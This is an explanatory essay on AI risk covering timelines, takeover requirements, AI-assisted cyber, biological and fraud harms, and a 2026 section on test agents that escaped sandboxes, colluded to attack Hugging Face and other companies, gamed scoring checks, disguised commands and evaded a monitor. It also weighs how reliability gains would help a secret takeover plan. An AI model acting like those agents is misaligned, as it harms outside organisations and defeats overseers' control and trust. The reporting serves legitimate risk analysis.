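*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AGI needs major scientific breakthroughs and that these are unlikely to come soon. The researchers it gives as examples expect different timelines. LeCun has said that AGI will take "years, if not decades", while the AI researcher Andrew Ng expects it to take many decades.

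Knowing that an idea is missing doesn't help much in predicting when someone will find it, and there may be no sign beforehand that a solution is near. After Claude had made progress on a related question about primes, but before Alpöge's announcement, Scientific American wrote that the Riemann hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

Famous surprises are a biased sample, though, because people forget the breakthroughs that never happened. Researchers have worked on catastrophic forgetting for many years, and leading models still don't learn continually. The Riemann hypothesis is also a precise question with a definite answer, whereas nobody can state exactly what a better learning principle would have to do. The date is therefore very uncertain, especially if AI starts to contribute ideas. A median forecast of 2050 still allows a substantial chance of a much earlier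 date.

### Would a takeover require every human ability?

A takeover requires only enough ability to gain control and keep it, not the breadth included in definitions of AGI, and human allies may supply some of what the AI lacks. An AI that is bad at plumbing or writing novels could still be dangerous. Anyone who cites a missing ability as a reason AI couldn't take over therefore needs to explain why a takeover would require the AI to have it.

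| Missing ability | When a takeover attempt would need it | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Continual learning | If the attempt lasts for months and opponents adapt | Notes, retrieval, or training a new version |
| Learning from few examples | In conflicts unlike anything in the training data | Practice in simulation, where a realistic one exists |
| Reliability over long tasks | Whenever one serious mistake would expose the plan | Checking by other copies, or a plan with fewer steps |
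| A model of the physical world | To run factories, laboratories or weapons | Human allies or specialised machines |

AI's poor reliability is probably the strongest protection for now. If a secret plan has 200 steps and each carries a 1 percent risk of discovery, it has about a 13 percent chance of staying secret. Copies that check each other's work would help less here than in mathematics, because an AI can't try a takeover 5,000 times and keep the attempt that worked. But weakening this protection doesn't require a theoretical breakthrough. Cutting the risk per step to 0.1 percent would raise the chance to about 82 percent, and developers have been making agents more reliable for years by scaling and refining known methods.

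## Can existing AI help people cause large-scale harm?

Existing AI can already do much of the technical work of a cyberattack, and it makes fraud and propaganda cheaper to produce. In biology, it helps novices a great deal with problems they can solve at a computer, but the largest laboratory trial found no clear benefit. AI-assisted fraud may already have cost more than a billion dollars in total, though nobody has good figures. The harm could grow even without further advances at the frontier, because existing abilities keep getting cheaper.

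Test scores measure what a model can do when somebody sets it up well. A model might score very well on a virology exam and still be little use to somebody who has never worked in a laboratory. Uplift is how much better people do with AI than with the other tools available to them, such as a search engine, so measuring it requires a comparison group. Records of real attacks are the only direct evidence of harm, but they are incomplete, because many victims don't disclose attacks and investigators often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

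A rough formula for the harm to expect in a year is

$$H = N\,p\,D$$

where $N$ is the number of attempts, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the average damage when one does. Uplift studies mostly measure changes in $p$. But if AI lets a fraudster send ten times as many messages for the same money, $N$ rises, and losses can grow even though no single message has become more convincing.

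### Cyberattacks

To break into a system, an attacker usually has to find a flaw in its software and then write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so they could repair their software first.

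The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73 percent of expert-level hacking puzzles. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps across all ten. But nobody was defending the network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it had access, but did not know whether it could succeed against well-defended ones.

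Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that this was a leap. It combined about fifteen tests, mostly of writing exploits, into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. The gain in finding flaws was less clear. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 percent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of the model, so people may have found more because they searched more. In curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer tool that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws,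 and that Mythos Preview's main advantage is in telling real and serious ones from the rest.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes GPT-6 Astra, released in September, as the company's first model with "Critical" cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the host computer.

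The evidence on uplift is much thinner. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said publicly that it had used Mythos Preview and other leading models to do a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. That would be a speedup of at least 17-fold, but it is the company's own estimate, it describes professionals, and there was no comparison group. It doesn't show how much a criminal with average skills would gain.

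Clubic, a French technology site, reported in November 2026 that the number of software flaws recorded that year had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025. It also reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws has also about doubled, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400. The count is a poor measure of damage because many of these flaws existed for years before anyone recorded them, and one flaw in a program that everybody uses can matter more than hundreds of others.

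Anthropic found the best documented attacks in which AI did most of the work while monitoring its own customers. In August 2025, the company described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, sometimes for more than $500,000. In November 2025, it described a spying campaign against about 30 companies and government agencies, which it attributed to a group backed by the Chinese state. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in only for a few decisions. The group broke into a few of its targets. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that turned out not to work.

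Anthropic published no total losses for either case. If all 17 victims in the first case had each paid $500,000, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million, less than 1% of the billion-dollar threshold for large-scale harm. Cyberattacks can pass that threshold without AI. NotPetya, malware made by Russian military hackers, spread around the world in 2017 and caused about $10 billion in damage, according to American officials. The worry is that AI will let less capable groups attempt similar attacks.

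### Biology

AI models now outscore specialists on some written tests of laboratory knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites a virology troubleshooting test on which the leading model answered 43.8 percent of the questions correctly, while virologists tested within their own specialities answered 22.1 percent correctly. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with experiments confirming that the pathogen works.

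The largest measured benefit of this knowledge to people who lack it comes from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, all solvable at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't using the models' full abilities.

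The results for laboratory work were very different. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off. Participants had eight weeks in a real laboratory to complete tasks that resemble stages in producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

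With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, people with AI were more likely to succeed. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a slight handicap and a substantial benefit, but a fourfold gain like the one on the computer tasks is unlikely.

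In a third kind of study, people write a plan but don't carry it out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, recruited 527 non-experts to plan imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either an unreleased Amazon model or an ordinary search engine. Experts rated the plans without knowing which people had used AI. The researchers counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least a tenth of the rating scale. Uplift met this standard for radiological plans and was smallest for biological plans. After Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a repeat of the test found no material uplift. The ratings are expert guesses about what would have happened if someone had carried out the plans.

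The most recent trial is also the weakest. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November study in which 20 novices wrote plans using either the company's new Beam model or Kimi K3, another developer's existing model. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But every participant had an AI, so the comparison shows at most whether Beam is more dangerous than Kimi K3. With only 20 participants, one extreme result can also shift an average a long way.

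Most of this evidence predates the best current models. According to an analysis cited in the biosecurity review by Chan and colleagues, the hands-on barrier is overstated because newer models can accurately guide a user through more of the laboratory work. Anthropic does not rely on the barrier. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the company can't be certain but, as a precaution, treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. Biologists who tested the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saves an expert meaningful time. They also found invented figures and overconfident plans. Testers tended to catch such errors if they knew the subject and to build on them if they didn't.

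People with some training may therefore gain more than novices, but the large trials have studied novices. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by a researcher who worked on one of these trials, calls for pilot studies of experts. It adds that nobody yet knows whether the trials overestimate or underestimate what AI does in the real world.

No biological attack is publicly known to have depended on AI. For such attacks, $N$ and $p$ are small, but $D$ could be enormous. If, hypothetically, AI raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add an expected thousand deaths a year. No trial of a few hundred people could detect a change that small, so the absence of measured uplift is only modestly reassuring.

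### Fraud and political influence

Fraud needs less skill, and AI already matches skilled people at parts of it. In a 2024 experiment, the security researcher Fred Heiding and colleagues sent 101 volunteers emails designed to make them click on a link. Generic scam emails fooled 12 percent of recipients. Emails that human experts had tailored to each person fooled 54 percent, and so did emails that AI had researched and written by itself. AI also removes almost all the time a person would spend tailoring an email to each victim, though the experiment measured clicks rather than money lost.

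Individual losses from AI-assisted fraud can be large. In 2024, the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million after an employee in Hong Kong joined a video call in which criminals had used AI to imitate the firm's managers. Total losses are much harder to find. Americans reported $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime to the FBI for 2024, most of it from fraud. If 6 percent of that came from schemes that would have failed without AI, then AI caused about $1 billion of those losses. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the percentage. Bengio and colleagues say the misuse of AI for scams and blackmail is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is are limited.

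In experiments on political persuasion, AI-written text can reportedly be as effective as human-written text. Actual campaigns have a weaker record. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign, according to the news site The Record. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents. Some of their claims spread widely enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed or recycled nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention.

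These figures measure output and, very roughly, reach. They don't show whether anybody changed their mind or their vote. Laboratory tests don't settle this either. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in a range that Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation on a simulated influence campaign, but the targets were also simulated, and the company called the result inconclusive.

### How existing abilities spread

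Even if the best models stopped improving tomorrow, people would still get better at using them. The novices who did worse than their own AI tools had plenty of room to improve. The same abilities would also become cheaper and reach models that no company supervises. OpenAI could ban the Russian and Iranian accounts because the operators used its servers, but it could not have stopped them from running an open-weight model on their own computers.

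The delay before this happens may be short. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. The true gap may be wider, since developers of small models often tune them to do well on popular tests. If a one-year lag also applied to hacking, something like Mythos Preview would run on home computers by the spring of 2027. But it would run slowly. The AI Security Institute allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated network, and a card that handled 100 tokens a second would need more than eleven days to process that many.

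Training such a model also takes less compute each year. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), the AI governance researcher Aaron Scher estimated how fast the compute needed to match an existing ability is falling. For each of several levels of ability, Scher fitted a line through the models that had set a record for reaching it with the least training compute. The median result was a 16-fold fall per year, and an average weighted by Scher's personal judgement was 60-fold. At those rates, the compute needed halves every two to three months. This is much faster than most estimates of general software progress, partly because of distillation from stronger models.

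One objection is that a few inefficient models drive the result. Suppose the first model to reach some score took 10²⁶ FLOP, although a better-run project could have reached it with 10²⁵. A year later, another developer reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The data would then show a 40-fold improvement, although the best available methods had improved only fourfold. But even if the compute needed fell only fourfold each year, it would fall to 1/64 of its original level in three years, so the objection affects how soon abilities spread more than whether they do. Scher also warned that the analysis was quick and might contain serious mistakes.

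Some dangerous abilities are already widely available. OpenAI treated even the fastest and cheapest of the three models it released in July as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The security startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the software flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading specialised AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5 percent of those it classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source.

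### Patching, safeguards and the remaining obstacles

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, but a discovery protects nobody until someone writes a patch and users install it. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any full year before 2026, according to the journalist Brian Krebs. Smaller projects have fewer people to do this work. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of its AI's discoveries, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers.

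Patches also carry a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. They can then write an exploit and use it against anyone who hasn't installed the update. Writing exploits is the task at which Mythos Preview improved most. Epoch AI expects that if such models became widely available, people would have to patch much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks. A hospital that can only update its equipment twice a year would be vulnerable between updates even if every flaw had a patch.

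AI companies also try to prevent misuse of their models. Anthropic sells the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted users. The company believes such measures keep the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons "low, but still not negligible". Earlier safeguards were weaker. In the study of 2025 models by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 percent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information.

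Safeguards are weakest on open models, because anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of the DNA model's training data. Other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further on data from those viruses.

The remaining protection comes from steps that AI doesn't make much easier. Someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and usually has to order DNA from a company that can screen the order. But many screening systems look for similarity to known dangerous sequences, so they could miss one that AI has rewritten. Automated laboratories may also eventually do some of the manual work.

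Fraudsters still have to move the money without a bank stopping them, so simple defences can still work. If someone who appears to be a manager urgently asks an employee for millions of dollars on a video call, the employee can hang up and ring the manager on a number the firm already has.

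## Can existing AI cause large-scale harm that nobody intends?

Software much simpler than today's AI has already caused large-scale harm that nobody intended, mainly because officials kept acting on its results after people complained. In 2026, AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests, although nobody had told them to. These incidents did limited damage and were far from a takeover, but some involved cooperation and concealment that a takeover would also need. People could also lose control gradually, without any AI seeking power.

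### Harm without advanced AI

From about 2005 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. In 2013 it began using a self-learning program that gave each application a risk score. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that lacking Dutch nationality could raise the score, and that officials reviewing high-scoring applications could not see what had raised it.

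The worst damage came from a rule unrelated to software. A parent who had left out a signature or underpaid a small contribution could have to repay the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until 2019. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, and compensation has since cost billions of euros. The program helped choose the victims, but officials and judges decided what happened to them. Some families were in trouble years before it was installed.

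From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to assess whether people on benefits had been overpaid. The government compared the earnings they had reported each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the system could divide the yearly figure by 26 and treat the result as each fortnight's pay. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly reported earning nothing. The system would record A$1,000 for every fortnight, and the government would demand back part of the benefits unless the person could prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before.

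The government claimed about A$1.76 billion (roughly US$1.2 billion) in this way from more than 400,000 people, and collected about A$750 million before it agreed to refunds. The average claim was about A$4,000, so this is the scattered kind of harm that California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out. According to a royal commission's 2023 report, government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. The commission also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

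The flash crash of 6 May 2010 was much faster. American regulators traced it to a program that a mutual fund company used to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought many of the futures and resold them to one another within seconds, which raised the trading volume and made the first program sell faster. Share prices fell about 9 percent, wiping out roughly $1 trillion on paper, then recovered most of the loss within half an hour. People had chosen the program's settings, and a British trader who had placed fake orders that day later pleaded guilty to fraud.

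An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped end the crash. Robodebt had no similar safeguard. The people who received false debts had little power to stop the scheme, and officials who knew about the legal doubts kept it going.

### Agents that left their tests

The programs in those cases followed rules people had set, whereas the AI agents in the 2026 incidents did things nobody had asked for.

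In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack practice software. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof, working alone and without internet access. Instead, agents found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and collected credentials. About a week later, they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The Decoder reports that credentials on four other platforms were exposed too.

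Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist then spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. (One of them was Ajeya Cotra, who made the 2020 forecast based on biological anchors.) They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

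Many of these agents had a task they couldn't do. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed came from those 198. The agents quickly worked out how to produce the hidden data without solving anything. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got it, so they looked for ways to fool the check. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scoring. OpenAI's scoring program made no such check, so the attack didn't improve the agents' scores.

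OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded this kind of cheating. Agents also rarely gave up, even on hopeless tasks, and took on goals from one another. One agent noted in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO".

People missed chances to stop the attack. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July didn't know how much this mattered. OpenAI had not applied its monitoring to these tests. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

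The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. In August the company checked records that its first search had missed and found a fourth incident, from January. A much wider search then found nothing else as serious. In all four incidents, the task was to find a piece of data in a fictional setting, and the model was told it had no internet access, but a mistake in setting up the tests had left the connection open.

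Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of data. An internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it within about an hour, and the model then got into a security company's database.

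Anthropic first called these incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer wants), because the models had apparently believed that everything they reached was simulated. It withdrew that judgement in September, after its researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blames biased reasoning that explained away inconvenient evidence, and recklessness in pursuing the task. It found no goals beyond the task, no attempt to hide evidence and no cooperation between agents.

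Part of the cause was probably that Anthropic favored usability when it chose which version of Mythos 5 to release. It had trained one version on exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, but it released another, trained without them, that employees found much more usable. Anthropic now calls this choice a mistake. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.1.

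Not all of these incidents result from misconfigured tests. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

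None of the reported damage comes near a billion dollars. The conditions were also unusual, because testers told the models to attack something and left out the safeguards that come with public products. When OpenAI added ChatGPT's usual instructions and software to its test, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. But developers will keep testing dangerous abilities without those safeguards, because that is how they find out what a model can do.

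### How far was this from takeover?

The agents never gained irreversible control, because OpenAI could still stop its tests and lock away the weights of the model mainly responsible. The table compares the agents' behaviour with what a takeover would probably require.

| Requirement | What agents did in 2026 | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that control would serve | Pursued test scores; some gathered access for the group | Clear evidence of a lasting aim beyond the tests |
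| Cooperation | About 700 agents shared the work of one attack | Discipline, since agents got in each other's way and a few refused to take part |
| Concealment | Disguised some commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts examined | A sustained effort to deceive people |
| Survival outside the developer's control | Gained administrator access to a research cluster | A known copy that the developer could not shut down |
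| Money and physical power | Mythos 5 tried to pay for a phone number | The money, which it failed to obtain |

The agents were limited by how long they could keep running. By the morning of 12 July, many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified, and activity against Hugging Face dropped. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable systems could keep running outside their operators' infrastructure, in networks that are hard to contain.

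The evidence on concealment is less reassuring. The OpenAI agents' tricks were meant to fool a scoring program, but they would also alter records that a person might read. Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With that reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests may miss dangerous abilities.

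Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models as of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

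Outside checks of this kind have limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released stronger models since July.

One of the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack is much more alarmed, and wrote in August that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full takeover. In the investigator's view, the next step would be a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, which leading models might be able to set up by early 2027. Newer models could then join and protect the operation while the company handed them more and more of its work.

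"Halfway" is hard to defend as a measurement. It is based on how many agents cooperated, how ambitious they were and how much they deceived, but in the remaining steps the agents would have to succeed against people who were looking for them and could switch off the chips. Still, none of those steps clearly requires a theoretical breakthrough. The agents would already be running on the developer's own chips, and ordinary progress could make them better at planning and concealment.

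### Losing control gradually

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an accumulative one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption worsen one another and weaken institutions. Eventually a shock that society would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

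The main objection is that societies repair damage. American regulators introduced new trading halts after the flash crash, and Australia refunded the Robodebt payments. Suppose that harms add $h$ units of damage a year and that institutions repair a fraction $\rho$ of the total each year. Damage then levels off at

$$D=\frac{h}{\rho}$$

With $h$ = 2 and $\rho$ = 0.2, damage settles at 10. If AI also weakened courts, newspapers and elections so much that $\rho$ fell to 0.05, damage would head toward 40. A society that breaks down at 30 would be safe in the first case but collapse after about 21 years in the second. The numbers are invented, but they show that Kasirzadeh's argument depends heavily on whether AI weakens people's ability to fix things, as well as on how much harm it does. In the Netherlands and Australia that ability survived, though putting things right took years.

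Unintended harms of these kinds don't require better hardware or new theory, since existing AI systems already contribute to them. More capable or cheaper AI could speed them up.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes another slow route to large-scale harm. Governments need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need them as staff and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence even where their votes count for little. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, employers and ministries have reason to use it, and those that hold back may lose to competitors. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens educated or content. People could keep their formal rights but lose the means to enforce them, even if no AI tries to take power.

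One objection is that people would see this coming. If AI systems reliably do what their users want, people could use them to work out how to keep their influence, and voters could tax AI profits or reserve some decisions for humans. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work but still vote and keep their savings. Defenders of the argument can answer that an AI loyal to one user doesn't stop a race among companies or states, and that pensioners live in countries that still depend on other people's work. The objection is strongest if the change is slow enough for voters to act while employers and governments still need them.

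Gradual disempowerment requires AI that can do most work as well as people and for less money, which existing systems can't. Whether that takes a theoretical breakthrough is as uncertain as it is for takeover. But cheap computing matters more than it does for takeover, which might begin with a few thousand agents, because replacing most workers would require running AI in place of hundreds of millions of people. If the first such AI cost ten times as much as people, as in Greenblatt's example, few employers would replace anyone. If chips stopped improving, better software would have to bring the cost down, and people would have longer to respond.

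## Should present harms come before superintelligence?

There is no good general reason to put present harms first. Someone who thinks the chance of AI takeover is far below 1 percent, or that work on preventing it achieves almost nothing, should prioritize present harms. But if the odds are what a typical AI researcher gave in 2023, an extra dollar spent on preventing takeover could easily do more good than one spent on present harms. The answer depends heavily on how much such spending helps, which nobody has measured. Step 6 of the argument also depends on the two aims competing, and they compete less than people on either side tend to suggest.

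### The case for present harms

In 2023 the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender asked readers of *Scientific American* to worry about the harm AI was already doing, such as wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography, instead of the end of humanity. Such harms are certain and their victims can be identified, so a government can compensate them, as Australia did after Robodebt. People also know roughly what to do about these harms and can check whether it worked. A laboratory that spends a billion dollars on preventing an AI takeover can't tell from the absence of a takeover whether the spending worked.

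Bender also doubts that forecasts about "AI" refer to anything definite. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), she argues that the term has been a marketing device since John McCarthy and others used it in a 1950s funding proposal. She says it now covers protein prediction, chess programs, translation and chatbots, so sellers can present success in one area as progress in all of them. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) add that they are criticizing the systems, the companies and the governments under their influence, not individual users.

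The point about the word is fair, but it is weaker now that single models have learned to write programs, prove theorems and break into computers. Dismissing such abilities also has a political downside. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the political left has mocked and ignored AI, leaving the debate about its future to the right. Anyone who assumes the technology doesn't work will also underestimate what it could do to workers.

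In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) lists three drawbacks of concentrating on superintelligence. Governments devote money and attention to controls that nobody can design until superintelligence exists. Large companies pose as the only credible guardians and escape antitrust and privacy law. And the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. El Louadi wrote in November 2025 that AI had shown no autonomous strategic awareness, a claim that became harder to maintain after hundreds of agents joined in attacking Hugging Face. He also rates the concentration of power, the danger he stresses most, as hard to do anything about, which weakens the claim that people know how to fix present harms.

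The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more moderate case in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They accept that AI may matter as much as electricity but object to treating it as a separate species. They worry that drastic measures against superintelligence would backfire if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. For example, a government that let only two or three companies build powerful models would create the concentration of power that El Louadi fears.

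### The case for superintelligence

The case for putting superintelligence first starts from the size of the harm. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that AI progress won't stop at the human level, citing Go, where AI went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. They think a superintelligent system would very probably pursue goals, and that these would very probably be the wrong ones.

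A takeover is also irreversible by definition. The Dutch government could compensate the parents it had wronged, but after a takeover nobody could compensate the victims or learn from the mistake. The problem has been neglected too. Banks, police forces, courts and security companies already spend a great deal on fighting fraud, hacking and discrimination, whereas until recently very few people worked on controlling AI more capable than themselves. The first people to work on a problem can often achieve more than those who join after many others.

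Some of the work on superintelligence has to start early. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that the means of slowing down together don't yet exist. Olson (2026), in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself*, reports a similar warning from leading AI researchers, who fear that people could miss their chance to act once AI begins improving itself.

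The case for taking AI takeover seriously doesn't depend on it being likely. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. The philosopher Huw Price answered in *Big bang, low bar* that the larger a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be to deserve serious attention. For example, an airline will ground a plane over a fault with only a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a crash.

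### Does talk of extinction draw attention away?

According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a British House of Lords committee called fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems. The committee thought catastrophic risks less likely but would not rule them out.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants read five headlines with short opening texts about extinction, present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of one newspaper to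 keep differences in tone from affecting the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, or how much it would matter.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause extinction-scale harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could be chance. Participants in every group considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

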